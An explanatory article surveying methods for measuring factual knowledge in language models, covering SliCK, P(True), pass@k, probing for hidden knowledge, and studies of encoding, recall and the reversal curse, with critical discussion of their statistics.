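In the training part of EntityQuestions, 24% of the facts were HighlyKnown, 25% MaybeKnown and 17% WeaklyKnown, three categories that are together called Known. The remaining 34% were Unknown. Sorting the whole dataset took more than 15 million model runs.

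Exact matching misjudges some answers. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that it had rejected and found that 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases of the gold answer, and 4 were more or less specific than it. For most facts, a few mistaken rejections don't change the result, because one accepted answer in 170 is enough to classify the fact as Known. But if a model always gives a correct answer in the same alternative wording, it could fail all 170 times.

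### How firm is "Unknown"?

Even with perfect grading, 170 failures do not prove that the model can never give the answer. If each try succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of no success would be (1 − *p*)¹⁷⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.018, so 170 failures rule out success rates above about 1.8% at the 95% confidence level. A fact that the model gets right 1% of the time would still have an 18% chance of being labeled Unknown.

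The tries are not independent, because 17 answers share each set of solved questions. If the set alone decided whether an answer was right, there would be only ten independent tries, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The true bound lies between 2% and 26%, depending on how much the choice of set affects the answers. Gekhman and colleagues found that it does affect them. When they used fewer than ten sets, fine-tuned models later answered more of the "Unknown" questions correctly.

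The bound also applies only to the chosen temperature. An answer missing from all 170 tries could sometimes appear at a higher temperature.

Nobody has a list of what a model really knows to check SliCK against, so Gekhman and colleagues tested the prediction that a model should still get truly unknown questions wrong after fine-tuning on other questions. They removed training questions that shared a subject or an object with the test questions, so that the fine-tuning could not teach the test answers directly.

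Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on different categories of facts, and none of the models answered more than 3.2% of Unknown test questions correctly. Accuracy on the other categories followed the expected order. A model fine-tuned on the natural mixture of facts, with training stopped at its best point, answered 98% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, 68% of MaybeKnown, 14% of WeaklyKnown and 2% of Unknown.

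Gekhman and colleagues infer that at most about 3% of the facts that SliCK labels Unknown are mislabeled. This estimate is reasonable if knowing a fact means being able to produce it. But it would miss any fact that is stored in the weights but never produced, before or after fine-tuning, which is why other researchers look for knowledge in a model's internal activations.

### Asking the model to judge an answer

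In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models a question and a proposed answer, and asked them whether the answer was "True" or "False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "True". Measuring it takes one run of the model, whereas SliCK takes 170.

They used it to have models judge their own sampled answers. With solved examples in the prompt, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the answers rated at 0.7 were correct. Calibration was worse without examples. Judging was also difficult because models tend to rate their own answers as plausible. Models judged an answer better when the prompt first showed them several of their other sampled answers.

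To test whether a model knows a fact, a researcher can replace the model's own answer with the gold answer and measure P(True), the probability the model assigns to that answer being true. If P(True) is high for "Punta Gorda", the model may know the fact even if it usually outputs "Belmopan". The researcher would also need to measure P(True) for Belmopan and other wrong answers, because a model that gives every plausible town a high P(True) would give Punta Gorda one too.

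Gekhman and colleagues compared this version of P(True) with SliCK. They computed P(True) for the gold answer to each test question and labelled the fact Unknown if the value fell below a threshold. They tried every threshold and measured the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the facts each method labelled Unknown. When both methods labelled the same share of facts Unknown, the model got many more of P(True)'s Unknown facts right than SliCK's. This means P(True) ranked the facts less well, since values that were too high or too low across the board would not alone explain a gap that remained after trying every threshold.

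The comparison is somewhat biased towards SliCK, because SliCK and the later check both require the model to produce an answer, whereas P(True) requires it to recognise one. Gekhman and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and it covers a single model. It still suggests that P(True) is a poor substitute for SliCK when looking for facts that a model will fail to produce.

### Pass@k: at least one success in k tries

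SliCK counts a fact as Known if even one answer in 170 is right. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, applies the same lenient rule to any number of tries. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) derived the usual estimator of pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, while testing Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs.

The simplest way to measure pass@10 is to sample ten answers and see whether any is right, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues instead sample a larger number of answers, *n*, count the correct ones, *c*, and compute

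pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* answers chosen at random are all wrong. To score a dataset, we average the result over its questions.

Suppose 2 of 100 sampled answers are correct. Then pass@1 is 0.02. For *k* = 10, the chance of missing both correct answers is (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) = 0.81, so pass@10 is 0.19. For *k* = 50, that chance is (50 × 49)/(100 × 99) = 0.25, so pass@50 is 0.75. Calculating pass@50 from the success rate of 0.02 instead gives 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64. Chen and colleagues show that this method gives estimates that are too low on average.

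The best temperature depends on *k*. For one version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because when there are many samples, variety makes it more likely that at least one is correct. A comparison of two models at large *k* can therefore depend on the temperature as well as on the models' abilities.

A high pass@100 is useful for programs when the programmer has automatic tests, because they can run all hundred attempts and keep one that works. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with a single attempt and 77.5% with a hundred. Someone who asks for the capital of Toledo District has no such test. If 2 of 100 answers are "Punta Gorda", they can't tell that those two are correct without the gold answer.

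Researchers still use pass@k for factual questions to find out what a model could produce. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question to compare the same models with and without a reasoning trace. A gain from reasoning at small *k* could just mean that answers that were already likely become slightly more likely. A gain that persists at large *k* suggests that reasoning lets the model produce answers it almost never gives otherwise.

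### Knowledge or luck?

With enough tries, a model can be right without knowing anything about the subject. If it picks at random among *m* equally likely answers, its chance of at least one hit in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)ᵏ:

| Possible answers | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Pass@100 is almost useless as a test of knowledge when a question has only 20 possible answers, but when it has 10,000, even one correct answer in 100 attempts is hard to attribute to blind guessing. *Thinking to Recall* therefore uses only four EntityQuestions relations, chosen because they have many possible answers and little ambiguity, with 250 questions from each. Questions within a relation also share a fixed, simple template, so differences in difficulty come mainly from the facts themselves.

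The same arithmetic applies to SliCK. A model guessing at random among 200 answers would be right at least once in 170 tries for 57% of facts, and SliCK would count all of those facts as Known. When a relation has few possible answers, it is therefore too generous to conclude, as Gekhman and colleagues do, that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact.

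In their counts, only 3% of facts for "What type of music does [E] play?" were HighlyKnown, but 71% were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. For "Who is [E] married to?", 22% were HighlyKnown and 35% were MaybeKnown or WeaklyKnown. We would expect the frequent but unreliable success on the music question from a model that keeps guessing among a few popular genres. Another explanation is that many musicians play several genres and the model names one that Wikidata doesn't record.

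A model can guess correctly by luck even when a question has many possible answers, because models don't guess evenly. Thousands of towns could be someone's birthplace, but a model that names London for every English-sounding name will sometimes be right. The predictions that Cao and colleagues studied were concentrated in this way. The chance of a lucky guess therefore depends on how many answers the model spreads its guesses over, which can be far fewer than the number that exist.

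The experiment with the hidden subject suggests a better baseline. For Scott McGrew, a researcher could ask the occupation question about a few hundred invented people with similar names and count how often the model answers "journalist". If the rate is 2% for both the invented people and McGrew, his WeaklyKnown label reflects luck. If it is only 0.1% for them but 2% for him, his name makes that answer more likely, and the model has probably stored something about him even though its greedy answer is never right.

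## Do models hold facts that they do not express?

SliCK and pass@k miss any fact that a model has stored but never produces. Researchers look for such facts by training a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to predict, for example, whether an answer is correct.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used a probe to test whether models hold more facts than they express, a surplus they call hidden knowledge. They first needed a definition of knowledge that applies to both activations and outputs.

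### Knowledge as a ranking

Their definition does not require the model to produce the answer. It starts from a list of plausible answers, some correct and some incorrect, and a scoring method, which is any procedure that uses the model to give each answer a number. We pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often the correct one scores higher:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

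A tie adds nothing to K. The full definition averages K over every wording of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is 1 and 0 otherwise. K is 1 only when every correct answer outranks every incorrect one.

A scoring method is *external* if it uses only the model's token probabilities, and *internal* if it can also use the activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

average K of an internal method > highest average K of any external method + Δ

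where Δ is a margin large enough to rule out chance differences.

Gekhman and colleagues tried three external methods. The first is P(a | q), the probability of the whole answer. Long answers score low on it because it is the product of the probabilities of all their tokens, so the second method takes the *n*th root of P(a | q), where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer. The third is P(True).

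They illustrate K with the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Answer probability | Length-normalised probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
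| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| *Wrong answers below Volvo* | | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *Wrong answers below Volvo Buses* | | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

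The two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", form eight pairs with the four incorrect ones. By answer probability, "Volvo" outranks every incorrect answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" outranks none, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. Taking the root of the probability lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so one fewer pair is ranked correctly. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, so that pair does not count as correct. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K* is 1.

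K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, so the usual cutoff of 0.5 would reject both. A rule that favours answers copied from the question would also score 8/8. The example shows how to calculate K, but supporting a claim about hidden knowledge requires many questions.

### Three models and 1,700 questions

Gekhman and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They took about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on four relations that are hard to guess and usually have one correct answer: spouse, manufacturer, record label and author.

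For each question, the researchers recorded the greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1. They added the gold answer when it was missing from these, which happened for 64% of questions. Another language model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers. The researchers estimate that exact matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct ones, depending on the relation.

The linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 questions about other facts, choosing questions for which the model's greedy answer was right. For each question, the greedy answer was the correct example and an error sampled at temperature 2 was the incorrect one. If the right answers had come from easy questions and the wrong ones from hard questions, the probe could have learned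 to recognise hard questions rather than wrong answers.

The probe's average K was higher than that of every external method for all three models and all four relations, and all 12 differences were statistically significant. P(True) was the best external method in every case. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than P(True)'s in relative terms (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The average gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

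Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve the answers. They let each method choose one of the sampled answers and averaged the accuracy over the three models:

| How the answer is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| At random from the samples | 13.3% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Highest answer probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
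| Highest probe score, with the gold answer added | 32.0% |
| A correct answer whenever the samples contain one | 44.3% |

Choosing answers by probe score improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 12%. The relative gain rises to about 52% when the gold answer is added to the candidates, but this method isn't usable in practice because it requires already knowing the answer.

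Gemma had the largest gap in K, but the probe improved its accuracy the least, from 22.7% to 23.7%. K counts every pair, so a probe can raise it by moving a correct answer from fiftieth place to tenth, which doesn't help someone who takes only the top answer. A large gap in K therefore doesn't mean that a better way of choosing answers would make the model much more accurate.

### Correct answers that never appear

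For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these cases the probe still ranked the added gold answer above every wrong candidate. Gekhman and colleagues give two figures for this:

- **9% of questions** meet two conditions: every sampled answer was wrong, and the probe ranked the gold answer first.
- **7.2% of questions** also meet a third: the model gave the gold answer a probability below 0.01.

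The third condition should exclude almost nothing. An answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 independent samples only about once in 23,000 times. The gap between 9% and 7.2% therefore probably has another cause, such as a difference in how the researchers counted the cases.

The gold answer ranked first in 9 of the 56 questions with no correct sample, which is too often to be luck. In the spouse relation, the models produced more than 200 different candidates per question on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the gold answer first.

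Grading errors are harder to exclude. If the grader rejected a correct answer because it was written in an unusual way, the model did produce the fact. The researchers checked 540 rejected answers by hand and found no mistakes, which rules out an error rate above roughly 0.6%. But each question had more than 200 candidate answers, so a 0.6% rate would still mean about one wrongly rejected answer per question. The true rate is probably much lower, since most rejected answers are plainly wrong. Reading every rejected answer for the 9% of questions that support the claim would be a more thorough check.

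### What else could the probe have learned?

The probe can't have learned the test facts from its training questions, because Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts. It also did almost as well with half as many training questions. But it could have learned some general feature that correct answers tend to share.

The results suggest that the probe learned more than which answers the model prefers. Preference alone could have separated the training examples, because the correct ones were greedy answers, to which the model assigns high probability, and the incorrect ones came from high-temperature sampling, which produces more improbable text. But the probe ranked an answer with a probability below 0.01 first. A probe that had learned only the model's probabilities could not do this, because it would rank answers much as P(a | q) does. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs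 on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) tests the distinction directly by training one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option that the model chooses. The activations carry both kinds of information, and the two diverge.

The form of the answer is another possible explanation. Every correct training example exactly matched a name in Wikidata, whereas the errors sampled at temperature 2 were more likely to have odd wording. The added gold answers also have the Wikidata form, so a probe that gave higher scores to conventionally written names would rank them higher. This alone is unlikely to put an answer first among 200, because many wrong candidates are conventionally written names too. To measure this effect, a control could add a wrong answer that the model never sampled but that has the same form, such as the gold answer to a different spouse question,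 and count how often the probe ranks it first.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that such surface features can matter a great deal. They had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments and predicted which conclusions were correct. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe, because the models often failed by writing fragments. Names of spouses and record labels offer fewer such clues.

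A probe can also pick up clues from the question itself. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate correct from incorrect answers across ten datasets. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe on these tokens reached 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.83 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for P(True).

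A probe on the last token of the question, before the model had written any answer, reached AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77. At that point, the probe could only detect whether the model was likely to answer correctly. Much of the AUC in such studies may therefore come from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

Two later papers propose controls for this. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) trains a probe on the activations of a different model that reads the same question. If this probe predicts the first model's errors equally well, it is using features of the question, not anything specific to the first model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with predictions from the prompt alone, including the question's category. The activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points, which was within the variation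 between test splits. On obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best prompt-only prediction.

K avoids this problem because it compares answers to the same question, so recognising a hard question does not raise K. *Inside-Out* therefore gives stronger evidence of stored facts than a high AUC across questions does.

Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one task often fails on another that requires different skills, although it can transfer between tasks that both involve recalling facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations, so their results don't show that it would work on others.

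### Recall or truth?

A probe might also detect that a model associates an answer with the subject, whether or not the answer is true. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is wrong, but it probably uses something it learned about Obama. A model that answers "Portland" for the little-known Brenda Johnston probably learned nothing about her that it could use.

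In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations can separate true answers from associated errors. They gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 sentences to complete and recorded one greedy answer for each. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the position where the model predicts the answer, and measured how much its predictions changed. They called a wrong answer an associated error if the blocking changed the predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

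| Method (LLaMA-3-8B) | AUC, correct answers against unassociated errors | AUC, correct answers against associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probe easily recognised errors that had little to do with the subject, but it was much worse at recognising associated errors, and answer probability was no better than chance at recognising them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. This distinction matters most for famous subjects, because associated errors made up 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular.

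The conclusion is a little too strong. An AUC of 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations carry some information that separates truth from mere association. The researchers also selected associated errors that relied on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so part of the similarity comes from the selection. They acknowledge this for one analysis and support it with other interventions.

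Their experiment used one answer per question, so it does not directly test the rankings in *Inside-Out*, but the objection still applies. A probe that detects only association would rank an actor's wife above hundreds of strangers, even if the model had never learned that the two are married. It would be less reliable at ranking her above the actor's sister or a frequent co-star. One could test for this by recalculating K using only wrong answers that the model associates with the subject. BMW is such an answer for the B58, and the probe ranked it below both correct answers, but one case can't establish that the probe detects more than association.

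*LUMOS* (2026) criticises studies of this kind because they rarely check what the model saw in training. If the training text is open, researchers could look for facts it never states and measure K on those. A probe of the model's internals that detects stored facts should lose its advantage on them. If the probe still often ranked the gold answer first, it would be using something other than stored facts.

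### Does the knowledge survive a change of wording?

Gekhman and colleagues define K as an average over many wordings of a question, but they tested only one wording because labelling and scoring the answers already took a lot of resources. Their results therefore don't show whether the probe would rank the same answers correctly if the question were phrased differently.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, suggest that it might not. They changed the form of true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish. They then trained probes on the changed statements and tested the probes on others of the same kind. This matters because a probe trained only on normal sentences might fail on the changed ones even if the activations still separated true from false.

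On a set of simple statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUC of at least 0.96. The AUC fell as the statements became less like ordinary text, measured by the probability the model assigned to them. P(True) fell more steeply than the probes did. Negation, however, had almost no effect on the non-linear probe. Questions the model answered correctly in a normal test were no more robust than the rest.

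Haller and colleagues infer that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to particular wordings. Some of their changes may also make the statements harder to read. A typo in an unusual name can make it unclear which person the sentence is about, and an automatic translation can introduce errors. In those cases the model may have stored the fact robustly but failed to identify the subject. Ordinary paraphrases would be a cleaner test, but the researchers note that they are hard to generate reliably.

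### Were all the external methods tried?

By the definition, hidden knowledge exists only if the internal method beats *every* external one, and no study can try them all. Gekhman and colleagues tried three, and also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, which worked poorly in early tests. A better external method could narrow or close the gap.

*Inside-Out* may underestimate how well P(True) can rank answers. Its P(True) prompt shows only one proposed answer, without the solved examples or other sampled answers that helped in the tests by Kadavath and colleagues. K also gives no credit for ties. In the Volvo example, counting the tie as half a pair would raise P(True)'s K from 5/8 to 5.5/8. If ties are common among high scores, K understates how well P(True) ranks the answers.

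A more serious problem is that the probe uses the model's activations and was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas the external methods had neither advantage. Either difference could produce the gap. A fairer test would train a second classifier on the same questions using only external scores, such as P(True), answer probability and answer length. If the probe still did better, training alone could not explain its advantage.

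The same problem affects a larger comparison. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) tested 18 fact-checking methods on nine datasets with three models. Methods that use activations generally did better than those that use output probabilities. But many of the activation methods are also trained, and trained methods often do worse on data unlike their training examples.

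Villuri and colleagues offer a different explanation for some apparent hidden knowledge, which is that the model is biased towards one answer. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" separated them almost as well, with an AUC of 0.887. The score for "YES" was always higher, but generally by more when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger difference before counting an answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without using the model's activations.

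A badly placed threshold cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Gekhman and colleagues also calculated P(True) from just the two tokens for "correct" and "incorrect", which ranks answers in the same order as the difference between those tokens' scores. So they had already included the kind of baseline Villuri and colleagues recommend, and the probe beat it in all 12 comparisons.

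### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters because each question requires so much sampling and grading. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a replication of their K measurements on much larger models, so we can't assume the 40% figure holds for those models.

Two studies give indirect evidence about whether the gap in K narrows as models grow. In the logic task, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.008 at 8 billion. If P(True) improves with size in the same way on factual questions, the gap in K should narrow. Haller and colleagues found that P(True) became slightly more robust to changes in wording as Llama models grew, while their non-linear probe was least robust on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. But neither study ranks many answers to the same factual question,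 and the logic task's prompt contains all the information needed to answer.

Even a successful replication would require access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models don't provide. Outside researchers have to look for stored facts in those models by studying their behaviour, for instance by checking whether a model that answers one question about a fact incorrectly can answer a different question about the same fact.

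## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing or out of reach?

If a model can state a fact in one setting but not in another, the fact is stored in its weights. Calderon and colleagues tested for this in 13 models, including closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, by asking each model ten questions about each of 2,150 facts. They call a fact *encoded* if the model has stored it, and say the model can *recall* the fact if it can produce it when asked.

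### Ten questions about one fact

The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers very likely include in their training text. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Six of the ten questions test encoding and recall:

| Task | What the model receives | Correct answer | What it tests |
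|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | The Wikipedia text up to the words "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| Contextual question | The same text, with a question about the bassist in place of the last sentence | Bobby Paterson | Encoding |
| Direct question, in two phrasings | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? | Bobby Paterson | Recall |
| Reverse question, in two phrasings | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? | Love and Money | Recall |

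The other four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all the questions, and the researchers dropped a fact if a web search turned up more than one possible answer to any of its questions.

Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 1. A question's grade is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

so partially correct answers and refusals don't count either way. The model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5. It encodes a fact if it passes at least one of the two encoding tasks, and it *knows* the fact if it passes all four recall questions.

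The models answered the recall questions both with and without reasoning, which is text a model generates before its final answer. The researchers turned reasoning off for the encoding tasks, because a model could otherwise work out an answer it had not stored.

The results sort each fact into one of five profiles. These are the percentages for five of the models (Gemma 3 is a family of open Google models, here with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters):

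| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | Only with reasoning | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
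| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro encoded but failed to recall 26% of all facts, and GPT-5 34%. With reasoning, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but failed to recall without it, and at most about 20% of the facts it had not encoded.

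Larger models mainly store more facts. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%.

Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. They conclude that models now get rare facts wrong mostly because they fail to recall them. This would change the training-frequency hypothesis, because the models would have learned most of the rare facts.

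### How much of the gap comes from the counting rule?

The definition of knowledge is stricter than the definition of encoding. A model must answer all four questions correctly to know a fact, but it needs to pass only one of two tasks to encode it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task and each question, independently of the others. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. These figures are similar to those of the strongest models, even though this model has no recall problem, since it does as well on a bare question as on the original passage.

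Some of the paper's checks don't address this. The researchers repeated the analysis with pass marks of up to 0.99 and reached the same conclusions. But a higher pass mark makes each question harder to pass, while still requiring the model to pass at least one of two questions on one measure and all four on the other. If the imaginary model passed each question only 80% of the time, it would score 96% and 41%, an even wider gap.

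They also found no significant difference between the pass rates of the two phrasings in any of 104 tests. But even when the pass rates are the same, the model can fail on different facts with each phrasing, and a known fact is counted as unknown each time this happens.

The same objection applies to the popularity result. Suppose the imaginary model passes 93% of the time on popular facts and 77% on rare ones, whether or not it sees the passage. It would be counted as encoding 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.7% of the rare ones, almost exactly the figures for Gemini 3 Pro, and as knowing 75% and 35%. That 40-point gap in recall is larger than the real one, which is 21 points. The rule alone can therefore produce a small gap in encoding and a large gap in recall, so the comparison doesn't show that rarity harms recall more than storage.

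GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Of the facts they did not know, the larger models failed in both directions on only 15% to 30%. For the rest, they passed both phrasings in one direction.

This supports the paper's claim that the facts are stored, but weakens its claim that they are out of reach. Most of the facts that a strong model "doesn't know" are clearly in its weights, because it can state them in answer to an ordinary question. But it seems harsh to call a fact out of reach when the model gets it right in one direction. The size of the recall problem depends heavily on how many questions a model must pass, and a fairer measure would compare the completion task alone with a single direct question.

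The figures for reasoning have a related weakness. If a model misses a fact on only one question out of four, a small improvement is enough for the fact to count as known, and such near misses are probably more common among encoded facts. Some of the difference between 40–65% and 20% would therefore appear even if reasoning helped all questions equally. Models also lose some facts when they reason, but the profiles count only those they gain. A useful control would be to run the models again without reasoning and count how many failed facts pass by chance.

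One analysis suggests that the gains from reasoning are not just luck. If reasoning only made a model's answers more varied, the model would more often get at least one of eight tries right, but it could not be right more consistently. With reasoning, the GPT-5 models and most of the Gemini models improved on both measures. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were not specially trained to reason and were only prompted to think step by step, more often got at least one try right but were consistently right less often. Separate experiments test why reasoning helps a trained model recall a simple fact.

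### Does the passage help the model guess?

A model can pass an encoding task without having stored the fact if it can work out the answer from the passage. The passages average 116 words and contain many clues. For example, the passage about the band Love and Money gives its city, the year it formed and the names of its other members.

Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent guessing by instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose answers that are hard to guess and that no other name or number could correctly replace, such as "Bobby Paterson." These precautions are sensible, but they don't measure how often a guess succeeds. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts with the same passages, which gives a rough upper limit on how often weak models guess correctly. A stronger model could guess more from the same clues. Testing a model on passages about events after its training ended would measure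 this, since it can't have stored the answers and every pass must be a guess.

Guessing from the passage probably doesn't change the main result much. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall about a third of the facts, and it failed in both directions on at most 30% of those. So the passage is the only evidence of storage for at most about a tenth of the facts.

### The reversal curse

Models were already known to have trouble with reverse questions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities and then asked about the same facts in the opposite order. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random so that a model could not have learned or inferred a pair from its earlier training. Each description fitted only one person.

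For one group of celebrities, the training sentences always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For a separate group, they always gave the description first, as in a sentence that identifies the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" as Uriah Hawthorne. The second group is a control for the first, because it trains the model to produce a name after a description. If the model can name the composer but not the director, it has no general difficulty with producing names.

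After fine-tuning, the models had learned the sentences but could not use them to answer questions in the reverse order. When a prompt gave the description of someone from the first group, the models assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

A simple explanation is how these models are trained. Training a model to predict text from left to right on a sentence that starts with Daphne Barrington makes the film more probable after her name, but doesn't directly make her name more probable after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this by comparing training methods. On one reversed task, GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80%, while Llama, a left-to-right model, scored 0%.

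The training examples also affect whether a model can answer reversed questions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model. It answered almost no reversed questions after training on forward facts alone, but about half after training on a different mix of data.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some reversals are unfair. "Punta Gorda is a town in Belize" doesn't imply that the town in Belize is Punta Gorda, because Belize has other towns. A valid test needs a reversed question that the forward fact answers. Berglund and colleagues ensured this by giving every person a unique description, and Calderon and colleagues by adding details where necessary. For instance, many films could have premiered at the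 18th Rome Film Festival, so Calderon and colleagues asked which film *by Paola Cortellesi* premiered there.

The reversal curse is much milder on real facts. GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions was only about nine points, and reasoning reduced it to two. Popular facts appear in many documents, some with the two names in the opposite order, so a model has often had a chance to learn both directions.

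Calderon and colleagues then gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form, with four options in an order that changed between attempts. They argue that a model that had not stored the reverse link should do badly on reverse questions in this form too. When the models had to produce the answer, 12 of the 13 had done worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The same pass rule applied to both directions, so it can't explain this result. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall one of them.

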